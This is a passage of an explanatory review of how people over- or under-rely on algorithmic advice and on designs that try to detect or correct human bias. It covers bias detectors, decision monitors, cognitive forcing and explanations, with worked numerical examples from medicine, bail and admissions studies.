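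General attitudes to AI did make a difference. Before the task, 1,230 of the participants had filled in a questionnaire about AI and automation. Those with a favourable view accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. This doesn't make sceptics better checkers in general, because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. A person who rejected everything would have scored 57 per cent, and one who accepted everything 43 per cent. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the sceptics' habit of rejecting correct values would have lowered their accuracy much more.

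Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also overturned fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. The extra work might have improved accuracy in a task where most suggestions were correct, and it could be dangerous where errors are rarer but more serious. Hotline staff in Allegheny County need a supervisor's approval to decline some investigations, which similarly favours accepting the algorithm's advice.

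### Advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence, or following advice only when it fits one's beliefs, can lead to unequal treatment even when the advice is impartial. Suppose a program predicts poor performance for 20 per cent of the teachers in each of two ethnic groups. If a school's managers act on 60 per cent of these predictions for the first group and 30 per cent for the second, they will penalise 12 per cent of the first group and 6 per cent of the second, a disparity that an audit of the program alone would miss.

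The exponent on the advice, β, can't be constant if the formula of Rastogi and colleagues is to represent this behaviour. It would have to change with the advice's content, for example from 1 when the advice matches the stereotype to 0 when it doesn't.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for selective adherence in Dutch experiments published in 2023. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc took this as evidence against automation bias, but participants may have followed both too readily.

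The second experiment gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow the advice when it predicted low performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. The label again made no significant difference, so people did not need to believe in an algorithm's objectivity to use its advice selectively.

These participants were members of the public, who do not make such decisions for a living. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with civil servants, they found no selective adherence. They ran this third experiment, the only one with officials, shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a discriminatory risk-scoring algorithm. The scandal may have made civil servants unusually careful about ethnicity, at least in an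 experiment. Their training could also explain the difference.

### Forgetting how rare something is

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is when judging how probable it is in a particular case. In a standard example, 1 per cent of women screened for breast cancer have it. The mammogram detects 80 per cent of cancers and clears 90 per cent of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 healthy women. So only 8 of the 107 women who test positive, or about 7 per cent, have cancer. Many people, including doctors, put the figure near 80 per cent.

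A program's warning works like a positive test, so an operator who ignores the base rate will take warnings about rare conditions too seriously. In the formula, this corresponds to γ below 1. The program's own base rate can also be distorted. If its developers train it on data from a dengue outbreak, it will later tend to misdiagnose ordinary flu as dengue.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, examined what happens when the two problems meet. They trained one program on equal numbers of invented patients with colds, flu and dengue, and another on data in which about 90 per cent of patients had dengue. Each of 46 participants diagnosed 60 patients with each program, answering first alone and then with its advice. The instructions described colds as the most prevalent human disease and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe.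 The researchers selected the cases so that both programs were right exactly half the time.

| | Balanced program | Unbalanced program |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer when the advice was right | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a right answer when the advice was wrong | 58% | 75% |

von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the unbalanced program's fixation on dengue and stopped listening to it, even when it was right. If so, noticing did not help them pick the right moments, because they gave up 25 per cent of their right answers to wrong advice while accepting only 12 per cent of the advice that would have corrected them. But the right advice they refused was probably often a diagnosis of dengue. For a patient in Europe with unspecific symptoms, refusing to change from flu to dengue is what the base rate recommends. The experiment counts such a refusal as under-reliance because this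 particular invented patient had dengue.

The unbalanced program still changed what people diagnosed. Advice from the balanced program multiplied the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold by 0.79, a 21 per cent reduction. The multiplier for the unbalanced program was twice as large (0.79 × 2.00 = 1.58), so its advice raised those odds by 58 per cent. As the session went on, participants also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the unbalanced program's advice, and less likely to choose it before seeing the balanced program's. They had apparently begun to absorb each program's pattern into their own first judgements.

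von Felten and colleagues call this a compound bias, in which the program's distortion strengthens the person's neglect of base rates. They conclude that participants at first neglected the difference between colds and flu but not the rarity of dengue. That seems generous. Before any advice, their model puts the odds of dengue against a cold at 0.63, or 63 diagnoses of dengue for every 100 colds, which is far too many for a disease with six local cases on the continent.

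The evidence for compounding is at best suggestive. The analyses were exploratory, and von Felten and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring on the program's answers could explain some of the same changes. However, experiments that Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot published in 2024 point in the same direction. People who interacted with a biased AI became more biased themselves, and more so than people who interacted with other people.

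### Keeping the answer and losing confidence

Advice can affect people who reject it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 440-person experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School, published that August in *Decision Support Systems*. After a short conversation, each participant decided how much money to give another player, predicted how much the other had given them, and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate, supposedly from an AI, that the researchers had set above or below their own, and made a final prediction.

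Participants were less confident after the advice, and confidence fell more among those who rejected it. The weight of advice doesn't capture this drop in people who keep their original number. A less confident pathologist might order a second test or give in more easily to the next objection.

Losing confidence is not necessarily a bias. When a source that is often right disagrees with a person, that person should usually be less sure of their answer, even if they keep it. The experiment also had no group without advice, so repeating the prediction might have lowered confidence by itself.

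Among participants whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48 per cent of the less confident moved towards the advice, compared with 14 per cent of the more confident. Salvador reports a smaller gap among those whose confidence and accuracy were poorly matched. Listening more when unsure is a sensible rule for people who know when they are likely to be wrong. However, the estimates in this experiment were not based on any analysis of the conversation, so the experiment can't show how much the rule would improve decisions with real advice.

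### When correcting one bias makes the decision worse

An operator can have several of these biases at once. Suppose a pathologist squares both the prior odds (γ = 2) and the advice ratio (β = 2), which combines confirmation bias with anchoring on the program. Suppose also that the pathologist weighs the slide correctly (α = 1) and that the program's evidence is independent of what the pathologist sees.

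If only one sample in five from a certain kind of patient is above the threshold, the prior odds are 1 to 4. Suppose the likelihood ratio in favour of "above" is 2 for the slide and 4 for the program. The correct odds are then 1/4 × 2 × 4 = 2, a probability of 67 per cent. The biased pathologist calculates (1/4)² × 2 × 4² = 2 and reaches the same answer, because the exaggerated expectation lowers the odds by the same factor as the exaggerated advice raises them.

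Suppose a training course stops the pathologist from anchoring on the program but leaves the confirmation bias. The odds become (1/4)² × 2 × 4 = 1/2, a probability of 33 per cent, and the pathologist wrongly decides that the sample is below the threshold.

The same two biases compound if the expectation agrees with the advice. Suppose that for another kind of patient, four samples in five are above the threshold. The program again favours "above" with a ratio of 4, but the slide is strong evidence against it, with a ratio of 1/32. The correct odds of "above" are 4 × 1/32 × 4 = 1/2. With both biases they are 4² × 1/32 × 4² = 8, so the pathologist is 89 per cent sure of "above", although it is the less likely answer.

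| Biases present | Probability of "above" when expectation and advice conflict | Probability of "above" when expectation and advice agree |
|---|---|---|
| None (the correct answer) | 67% | 33% |
| Both | 67% | 89% |
| Confirmation bias only | 33% | 67% |
| Anchoring only | 89% | 67% |

When expectation and advice agree, removing either bias brings the estimate closer to the truth, but the pathologist still chooses wrongly unless both are removed. When they conflict, the two biases cancel exactly, so removing only one makes the estimate worse. The exact cancellation depends on the numbers chosen here, but biases that pull in opposite directions will often partly offset each other.

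A hospital that taught its pathologists only to resist the program would therefore improve their estimates for some patients and worsen them for others. The hospital could not tell which biases they had from cases where expectation and advice conflict in this way, because a pathologist with both biases gives the same answer in those cases as an ideal one.

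## How a machine can detect that a decision is biased

A single answer rarely reveals a bias. A pathologist who enters 60 per cent after seeing a program suggest the same figure may have copied it or counted the cells. A bias detector, a model or rule that flags a decision as probably biased, therefore has to compare the decision with something else. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) proposed that AI systems could observe people's behaviour, detect their biases and help to reduce them. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test a detector, but other researchers have tried four approaches.

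| Approach | Input | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare decisions with outcomes | Case records, decisions and later results | Predict each case's risk and look for decisions that don't fit the results | Groups of cases, or individual operators, with systematic mistakes | The operator knew something the model didn't |
| Compare a decision with the operator's habits | The operator's past decisions and the facts of each case | Predict what this operator would normally decide | A flag on an unusual decision | Habitual mistakes look normal |
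| Examine the process | Clicks, viewing times and the order of cases | Measure how far the behaviour departs from a reference pattern | A score for each session or decision | An expert's efficient search looks biased |
| Predict choices from a conversation | A transcript, personal details and the coming choice | Ask a language model what the person will choose | A predicted choice | A preference looks like a bias |

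### Comparing decisions with outcomes

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used the records of 246,265 visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015 to study how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a blocked heart artery. Doctors ordered a test after 2.9 per cent of visits, and 14.6 per cent of the tested patients then received a stent or a bypass operation, which the study counts as a positive result. The researchers trained a program to predict positive results from information available when the patient arrived, such as age, main symptom and earlier laboratory values. They applied it to patients whose records they had not used to train it.

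Unnecessary tests were easy to find because every tested patient has a result. Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, which looks like reasonable value by American standards, but it cost $46,017 for the fifth of tested patients with the highest predicted risk and $1,352,466 for the fifth with the lowest.

It is much harder to find patients whom doctors should have tested but didn't, because the hospital has test results only for the patients its doctors chose to test. This is called the selective labels problem. A program that learns from the tested patients may badly misjudge the untested ones.

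Suppose 100 patients look identical in the records. The doctor notices that 20 of them are pale and sweating, and tests only those. Eight of the tests find a blockage. The records don't include the paleness or sweating, so the program learns that patients with these records have a 40 per cent risk and predicts 32 blockages among the 80 untested patients. If the untested patients' real risk is 2.5 per cent, only two have a blockage. A detector built on this program would flag all 80 decisions not to test as mistakes, although the doctor had used better information than the program had.

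Something like this happened in the hospital's data. The program's predictions implied that testing the remaining high-risk patients would produce 2,738 positive results, compared with the 266 that doctors had found in the same part of the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. For some patients, they had electrocardiograms that the doctors had seen but that had not been included in the program's data. When they added these recordings, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients, which suggests the doctors had good reason to be less concerned about them than the original predictions implied.

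Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used the program only to choose which groups of patients to study, and looked at what happened to them afterwards. Medical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of a serious heart problem or death within 30 days is at least 2 per cent. In the highest of ten risk bands, 15.6 per cent of the untested patients had such an event. This band contained only 0.15 per cent of untested patients, but the rate for the top two bands together was still 8.3 per cent.

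Doctors seem to have overlooked the danger in many of the high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an electrocardiogram. If they had recognised it but decided that the patients were too frail for treatment, they would at least have ordered an electrocardiogram, which is cheap and harmless. Of these patients, 4.3 per cent had a serious event within 30 days.

A natural experiment supports this conclusion. Emergency department staff tested more patients on some shifts than on others, and patients did not choose their shift. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts with the least, a reduction of about a third. Across all patients, more testing made no clear difference to health.

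The pattern also helps to separate errors of judgement from bad incentives. Doctors who misjudge risk can test too many people and also leave high-risk patients untested, whereas earning money from each test gives a doctor a reason only to test too many.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer then compared the information that predicted doctors' decisions with the information that predicted the test results. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than other patients with the same predicted risk. Chest pain does indicate a blockage, but doctors gave it too much weight and gave too little to past laboratory values and vital signs. The model that best predicted their decisions used 49 variables, while the best model of the same type for the test results used 224. These findings suggest what a doctor should look at again, which is more than a doctor would learn from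 being told only that the decision is probably wrong. They are less certain than the evidence of missed cases, because information missing from the records could be related to symptoms such as chest pain.

All of these results concern groups of patients. Even the shifts with the highest testing rates tested only 32.3 per cent of the highest-risk patients, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer do not recommend testing all of them. A detector that flagged every untested patient in this group would flag many whom the doctor had been right not to test.

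### Allowing for other aims and hidden information

*Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judges, notes that operators may also overrule a program because they have other aims. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) developed a test that allows for differences in both aims and information. It flags decisions that are inconsistent with accurate beliefs about risk, whatever the judge saw in the courtroom and however strict the judge wanted to be.

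As in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, the outcomes of detained defendants are missing, but differences between judges can narrow down the possibilities. Suppose that a court assigns 100 defendants at random to a strict judge and another 100 to a lenient one:

- The strict judge releases 60 people, of whom 6 fail to appear.
- The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 15 fail to appear.

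If the lenient judge had released the other 10, between 15 and 25 defendants in total would have failed to appear. The strict judge's defendants are similar, so about 15 to 25 of them would also have failed to appear if all had been released. Six of these failures were among the people the strict judge released, which leaves 9 to 19 among the 40 detained. Between 22.5 and 47.5 per cent of the detained group would therefore have failed to appear.

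This calculation doesn't cover defendants whom even lenient judges detain. *Man and machine* describes how a 2018 study of bail decisions accounted for them by simulating a range of assumptions about what they would have done if released. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that predictions may be badly biased if they assume detained defendants would behave like released ones with similar records, because judges probably use information that the records leave out.

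Rambachan then compares the people a judge released with the people the same judge detained. Suppose the judge released some defendants with serious records, 35 per cent of whom failed to appear, and detained some with minor records, of whom at most 20 per cent would have failed to appear. A judge who predicts risk accurately will release people below some threshold of risk and detain people above it. Because the released group's average risk was 35 per cent, the threshold must be at least that high. But the detained group's average risk was at most 20 per cent, so the threshold must also be no higher than 20 per cent, which is impossible.

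Hidden information can't explain this contradiction. The judge may have noticed something reassuring about the defendants with serious records, but those the judge then released still had a failure rate of 35 per cent.

A judge could still have different thresholds for different people, for example by being stricter with those accused of felonies. The researcher therefore has to decide which characteristics might affect the threshold, and the test compares only defendants who share them. Rambachan proves that if every recorded characteristic could change the threshold, the test will generally find no mistakes, because a suitable threshold can explain almost any decision. The test also fails if the missing outcomes could take any value.

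Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York City judges who heard the most cases in his data for 2008 to 2013, at least 5,000 each. He repeated it with thresholds that could vary by race, by race and age, or by race and the seriousness of the charge. At least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear. Their decisions differed too little between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants. The true share could be higher, because the test counts a judge only after ruling out every other explanation its assumptions allow.

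The result identifies judges rather than individual rulings. In Rambachan's simulations, letting an algorithm make only these judges' decisions at the extremes of risk, where the mistakes occurred, improved the worst-case outcome by up to 20 per cent and never worsened it. Letting it make all their decisions could worsen that outcome by up to 25 per cent, depending on how one weighs detention against missed court dates. Flagging every decision by these judges would therefore flag many that were better than the algorithm's.

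### Comparing a decision with the operator's habits

Outcomes often become known late or never, as with the pathologist's false negatives. A detector can work without them by comparing a decision with what the same person usually decides. The management article *Onboarding AI* (Babic, Chen and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a company could introduce an AI system in stages and use it as a "monitor" in one of them. The system learns to predict a particular employee's decisions and alerts the employee when a choice does not fit the pattern.

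A program could learn how a pathologist's estimates depend on the visible features of a slide. If it predicted 40 per cent for a new slide and the pathologist entered 60, it would flag the difference. The pathologist may have been tired, confused two slides, or followed another program's advice without checking it.

Older research gives some reason to think this could work. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built simple statistical models of 29 clinical psychologists who had diagnosed patients from personality test results. The models used only the psychologists' judgements, not the correct diagnoses, but most were slightly more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. Such a model applies a person's usual rule more consistently than the person does.

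A monitor that predicts an expert's usual answer also reproduces the expert's usual mistakes. Suppose that a pathologist regularly overestimates slides with inflamed tissue by ten points. On one such slide, where the true share is 20 per cent, the pathologist counts carefully and enters 20. The monitor predicts 30 and flags the correct answer. If the pathologist then changes the entry to 30, the laboratory will run a genetic test on a sample below the 25 per cent threshold. On the other inflamed slides, the pathologist makes the usual mistake and the monitor flags nothing.

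A monitor that checks whether a person's decisions are consistent can detect lapses, but it can't detect a bias that affects most of those decisions, because consistent decisions can still be wrong. It will also flag some harmless variation. If its threshold is two standard deviations from the prediction, and the differences follow a bell curve, it will flag about 5 per cent of estimates even when nothing unusual has happened.

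A monitor might find that the order of cases influences decisions. Daniel Chen, who co-wrote the proposal, had studied American asylum judges with Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue. In 2016 they reported that judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had granted asylum in the previous case. The previous ruling should make no difference, because the merits of one application are unrelated to those of the next. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was the gambler's fallacy, the tendency to expect independent events to balance out, such as expecting a coin to land on tails after several heads. A judge who has just seen a deserving applicant may feel that another is unlikely to follow. The researchers could not completely rule out that the next case merely looked weaker by contrast.

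Even a reliable pattern like this doesn't show which rulings the bias changed. Suppose judges would normally reject 70 out of 100 applicants, but reject 73.3 out of 100 when the previous applicant was successful. Only 3.3 of those rejections, or about one in 22, are due to the order. A detector that flagged every rejection after a successful applicant would be wrong about 21 times out of 22.

If the monitor's training data include the previous ruling, it will learn that this judge tends to reject people after a grant and will treat such a rejection as normal. The designer has to leave the previous ruling out, or compare predictions with and without it. Gulati and colleagues raise a related concern that decision-support systems in courts, university admissions and recruitment learn from human decisions that already reflect the gambler's fallacy.

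### Examining how the operator reached the decision

A detector can also look at what an operator did before deciding. This helps detect automation bias, because a pathologist who never viewed most of the slide can't have checked the program's figure against it.

Emily Wall and colleagues proposed six measures of this kind in 2017 for people who explore data on a screen. The simplest asks whether someone has looked at fewer items than expected. If a screen offers N items and a person makes k selections at random, the expected number of different items is

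E = N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^k)

The term (1 − 1/N)^k is the chance that a particular item is still unopened after k selections. If the person actually opened u different items, the score is

coverage bias = 1 − min(1, u / E)

Suppose software divides a slide into 50 regions and a pathologist makes 30 selections. Random selection would cover about 22.7 different regions on average. A pathologist who looked at 23 regions scores 0, and one who kept returning to the same 10 scores 1 − 10/22.7 = 0.56.

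The other measures apply the same idea to the properties of the items. For example, a manager comparing job applicants may open many files, nearly all from people who went to the same few universities. While the manager is still working, the software can compare the universities in the opened files with those of all applicants. Gulati and colleagues describe a similar way to detect confirmation bias. If someone believes in a dietary supplement, a program could compare the articles they read with the full range available.

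These scores measure how unevenly people look, which is not always a fault. Random selection is a convenient baseline, but it is not how a pathologist should choose regions. An expert who recognises at once which 10 regions contain tumour and studies them closely would score worse than a beginner who clicks all over the slide, but might give a better estimate. People can also open a region without taking in what it shows, as the research on complacency found with instruments.

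A more specific rule can describe the sequence of actions that a particular bias would produce. In a study published in 2013, Rebecca Crowley and colleagues wrote such rules for eight biases and mental shortcuts and applied them to pathologists diagnosing slides on a computer. The software recorded what the pathologists looked at, what they noted and which diagnoses they considered. It could identify, for example, someone who stopped searching after the first abnormality and missed another. About half of the diagnostic errors occurred together with at least one of these biases. However, the pathologists used anchoring appropriately at least as often as they used it in a biased way. The software could distinguish the two because the researchers already knew the correct diagnoses, which a hospital wouldn't know for new patients. Gulati and colleagues also note that approaches in which experts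 observe people performing a task are hard to extend to many tasks.

A machine can look for bias in the sequence of a person's decisions. In 2022, Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues developed a model for people who judge many cases in a row, such as university admissions staff. It estimates how strongly a reviewer's recent decisions are influencing the current one. The anchor in this case is the reviewer's last few decisions rather than a number on the screen.

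Echterhoff and colleagues first used the model to correct decisions that people had already made. This increased agreement with the reference answers by 2 per cent on a large set of admissions decisions and by 5 per cent in an online study of product preferences. In another online study, the program chose the order in which people saw the cases to reduce the influence of their earlier decisions, and agreement rose by 7 per cent.

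Changing the order of cases avoids telling anyone that they are biased, but it works only if several cases are waiting and none is urgent. A program that balances strong and weak cases must also estimate each case's strength in advance. If it underestimates applicants from certain schools, it will misjudge the strength of the cases the reviewer has just seen and may choose the wrong one to show next.

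### Predicting choices from a conversation

More and more people make decisions while talking to a chatbot, and the conversation might show when they are prone to bias. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested this with 1,648 participants. Each talked to a chatbot and then made one of six choices that psychologists and economists have used to study two biases:

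- The framing effect occurs when a different description of the same options changes what people choose. For example, some participants chose between public transport and a car after reading about the environment, and others chose without this information.
- Status quo bias is a preference for whatever option is already in place. Some participants chose between two college jobs, while others learned that they already had one of them.

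In the conversation before the choice, half of the participants answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. The others had to compare several artists' fees, ratings and numbers of shows, and remember details for later, and they reported much higher mental demand. Two of the three framing effects were clearly stronger after the hard conversation. Status quo bias appeared in two of the three problems that tested for it, and the difficulty of the conversation made no difference to it.

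Pilli and Nallur then asked language models to predict each participant's choice. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, which they judged the best of seven models, was right. Each problem had two options, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Choice | Model saw only the choice | Model also saw personal details | Model also saw the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: a risky or a safe plan | 52% | 62% | 60% |
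| Framing: distance in miles or minutes | 47% | 48% | 48% |
| Framing: public transport or car | 34% | 47% | 63% |
| Status quo: dividing a budget | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Status quo: an investment | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Status quo: a college job | 61% | 56% | 53% |

The conversation clearly improved the model's predictions for two of the six problems. But accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced the participants' replies with random text, so the model was apparently responding to the kind of conversation that had taken place rather than what individuals said. The model might help a designer predict which situations make people biased, but there is little evidence that it can predict which of two people in the same situation is more likely to be biased.

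The predictions also exaggerated the biases. Pilli and Nallur measured the difference between groups with Cohen's h, which compares two percentages. For the college jobs after an easy conversation, h was 0.46 among people, about the difference between 50 and 28 per cent choosing an option. It was 2.78 in GPT-4.1's predictions, about the difference between 100 and 3 per cent. The model predicted that nearly everyone would be swayed by which job they already had, so its predictions could not distinguish the people who were swayed from the rest.

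People showed a clear bias in six of the 12 combinations of problem and conversation. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4.1's predictions showed a bias in all six, but also in three of the other six. Telling it to act like a person highly susceptible to biases raised the number of false alarms from three to five. GPT-5, a newer model, matched the human pattern less often than GPT-4.1 did with the neutral prompt. All seven models tested date from 2025, so these results may not apply to current ones.

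A more accurate model would still predict what people choose, not whether their choices are biased. A professor who stays at the current college may be avoiding change or may prefer that college. Researchers can detect status quo bias by comparing groups who saw different versions of the problem, but each person saw only one version. Detecting bias in one person's choice would require knowing what that person would have chosen in the other version.

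### How many flags would be right

A detector's usefulness depends heavily on how common biased decisions are, just as the meaning of a positive mammogram depends on how common cancer is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are biased. A detector with a sensitivity of 80 per cent flags 80 of them. If its specificity is 90 per cent, it also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 900 unbiased decisions, which is 90. Of its 170 flags, 80 are right, or 47 per cent.

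Suppose that operators revise 60 per cent of the correctly flagged decisions and 20 per cent of the wrongly flagged ones. They correct 48 biased decisions (0.6 × 80) and spoil 18 unbiased ones (0.2 × 90). This assumes that revising a biased decision always makes it right and revising an unbiased one always makes it wrong. In practice, an operator may replace one wrong answer with another, or correct an unbiased decision that happened to be wrong.

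The result is quite different when biased decisions are rarer, even though the detector and the operators behave exactly as before.

| Biased decisions per 1,000 | Flags | Flags that are right | Decisions repaired | Decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 170 | 47% | 48 | 18 |
| 40 | 128 | 25% | 19 | 19 |
| 20 | 114 | 14% | 10 | 20 |

At these rates, the detector does more harm than good if fewer than 4 per cent of decisions are biased. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue estimated that the order of cases changed about 2 per cent of asylum rulings. A detector for that bias alone would need a much lower false-positive rate.

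A designer can make a detector more cautious by having it flag only the clearest cases. This might lower sensitivity to 50 per cent but raise specificity to 98 per cent. If 20 in every 1,000 decisions are biased, the detector then flags about 30. Operators repair 6 decisions and spoil 4, a net gain of 2. The detector now misses half of the biased decisions, but it interrupts people far less often.

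The benefit also depends on whether operators can tell true flags from false ones. If they revised 40 per cent of both in the original example, they would repair 32 decisions and spoil 36. How the machine prompts them to reconsider may therefore matter as much as how well it detects bias. Some wrong revisions can also do much more harm than others. A doctor who reconsiders and orders an unnecessary heart test wastes money and exposes the patient to some risk, but if the doctor drops a necessary test, the patient may die.

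To measure these rates for its own detector, a hospital would need experts to agree on what counts as an error and to review a sample of decisions without knowing which ones the detector had flagged. The sample would have to include unflagged decisions, because that is where the missed biases are. In the original example, 20 of the 830 unflagged decisions are biased. A random sample of 100 would contain only two or three of them, too few to reliably estimate how many the detector misses.

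## Making the operator think before accepting advice

A bias detector has to choose which decisions to flag, and many of its flags will be wrong. Designers can avoid this problem by treating every case alike. If the software always asks the pathologist for an estimate before it shows the program's figure of 60 per cent, nobody needs to work out which estimates are biased. But the extra step also slows down all the decisions that would have been sound without it.

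Cognitive forcing is a design that makes the operator think at a set point in the decision. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, gives the examples of checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors must name an alternative before they accept a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite evidence that forcing doctors to think at the moment of decision improves diagnosis more than teaching them about biases in advance.

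The other common remedy is to explain the advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, similarly divides remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the program and how reliable it is.

### What researchers expected of explanations

An explanation gives the operator something to check. If a program highlights the cells behind its figure and many of them are plainly inflamed tissue, the pathologist has a reason to reject the figure. In early experiments, people made more accurate decisions when the program explained its advice, which seemed to support this idea. However, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the programs in these experiments were more accurate on their own than people working either alone or with the program.

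When a program is highly accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy. Suppose a decision has two possible answers, and an explanation raises acceptance from 70 to 80 per cent for right and wrong advice alike. If the program is right in 90 of 100 cases, the operator gains nine right answers and loses one. If it is right in only 50, the operator gains five and loses five, so accuracy does not change.

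Bansal and colleagues therefore used programs that were about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The programs were right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Everyone who had a program's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

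On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent when they saw the program's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of the answer. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve scores in the other two tasks either. In the beer and logic tasks, explaining the program's answer made people more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations written by a person did no better than the program's.

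The book reviews were an exception. When the program was wrong, people who saw explanations did about 5 per cent better than people who saw only the program's confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from them to rely on the program less.

Fluent text may be especially persuasive. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites experiments in which people believed plausible written explanations without checking their accuracy or logic, and it proposes showing such explanations only when the operator's trust is low.

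### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that earlier explanations failed because checking them took as much effort as doing the task. For example, a program might explain its estimate of the calories in a photographed meal by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking that list is about as hard as estimating the total, whereas accepting the answer takes no effort. If people weigh effort against benefit, explanations should help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

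In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. It explained each suggestion by highlighting a path from the start to that exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people shown the path accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. The same path written out in words ("left, up, right") was harder to follow and did not reduce over-reliance. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

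In a small additional test, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to follow advice they know to be wrong. This is reassuring about people's motives, but the colouring is not a practical remedy, because a program that could detect its own mistakes could correct them.

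The other results also depend on an unusual feature of mazes, which is that a path crossing no walls proves the exit is right. In these experiments, every wrong answer also came with visible proof that it was wrong. Highlighting a word in a beer review, by contrast, proves nothing about the review as a whole. In pathology, a program's work can be partly checked. If the program outlines every cell it has counted as tumour, the pathologist can quickly check the outlines in one small region, but checking all of them would mean doing the slow count that the program was supposed to replace.

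### Explaining more than the program's choice

An explanation that argues only for the program's answer may work like a sales pitch, so Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations that gave both sides. One version highlighted the strongest evidence for each of the two likeliest answers. Another did this only when the program's confidence was below a threshold (about 89 per cent for the reviews). People then agreed with the program less often in the uncertain cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. For each set of reviews, the program was right in 18 of the 25 uncertain cases, so a design that made people doubt it in those cases could lead them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

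Contrastive explanations address the mistake the operator is likely to make. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had software predict the answer a person would probably choose and explain how the program's choice differed from it. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's ability to decide without help, compared with explanations that only justified the program's choice. Decisions were no less accurate. This gain in skill matters if long use of a program weakens people's own judgement, but a more skilled person may still accept wrong advice.

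Software can also show only part of an explanation. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which software highlighted the parts of an explanation that matched the user's own reasons. People agreed with the program more often but relied less on its wrong advice, so the extra agreement must have been with correct advice. The method is risky when the operator's own reasons are bad, because the highlighting would draw attention to whatever in the explanation seems to support them.

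Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks these methods change too little. Even designs that withhold the recommendation at first usually explain only the option the machine prefers, which gives the operator little help in judging the others. Miller proposes that the program offer evidence for and against any option the operator is considering, instead of recommending one. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) takes up this proposal as an alternative to what it calls the "recommend and defend" approach.

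Without a recommendation, the pathologist has no figure to copy but must weigh all the evidence alone, and will lose accuracy if the program is better at weighing it. The program that Agarwal and colleagues tested was more accurate than most radiologists, so withholding its conclusion could make diagnoses less accurate than they would be if radiologists learned to use it well.

### Three kinds of cognitive forcing

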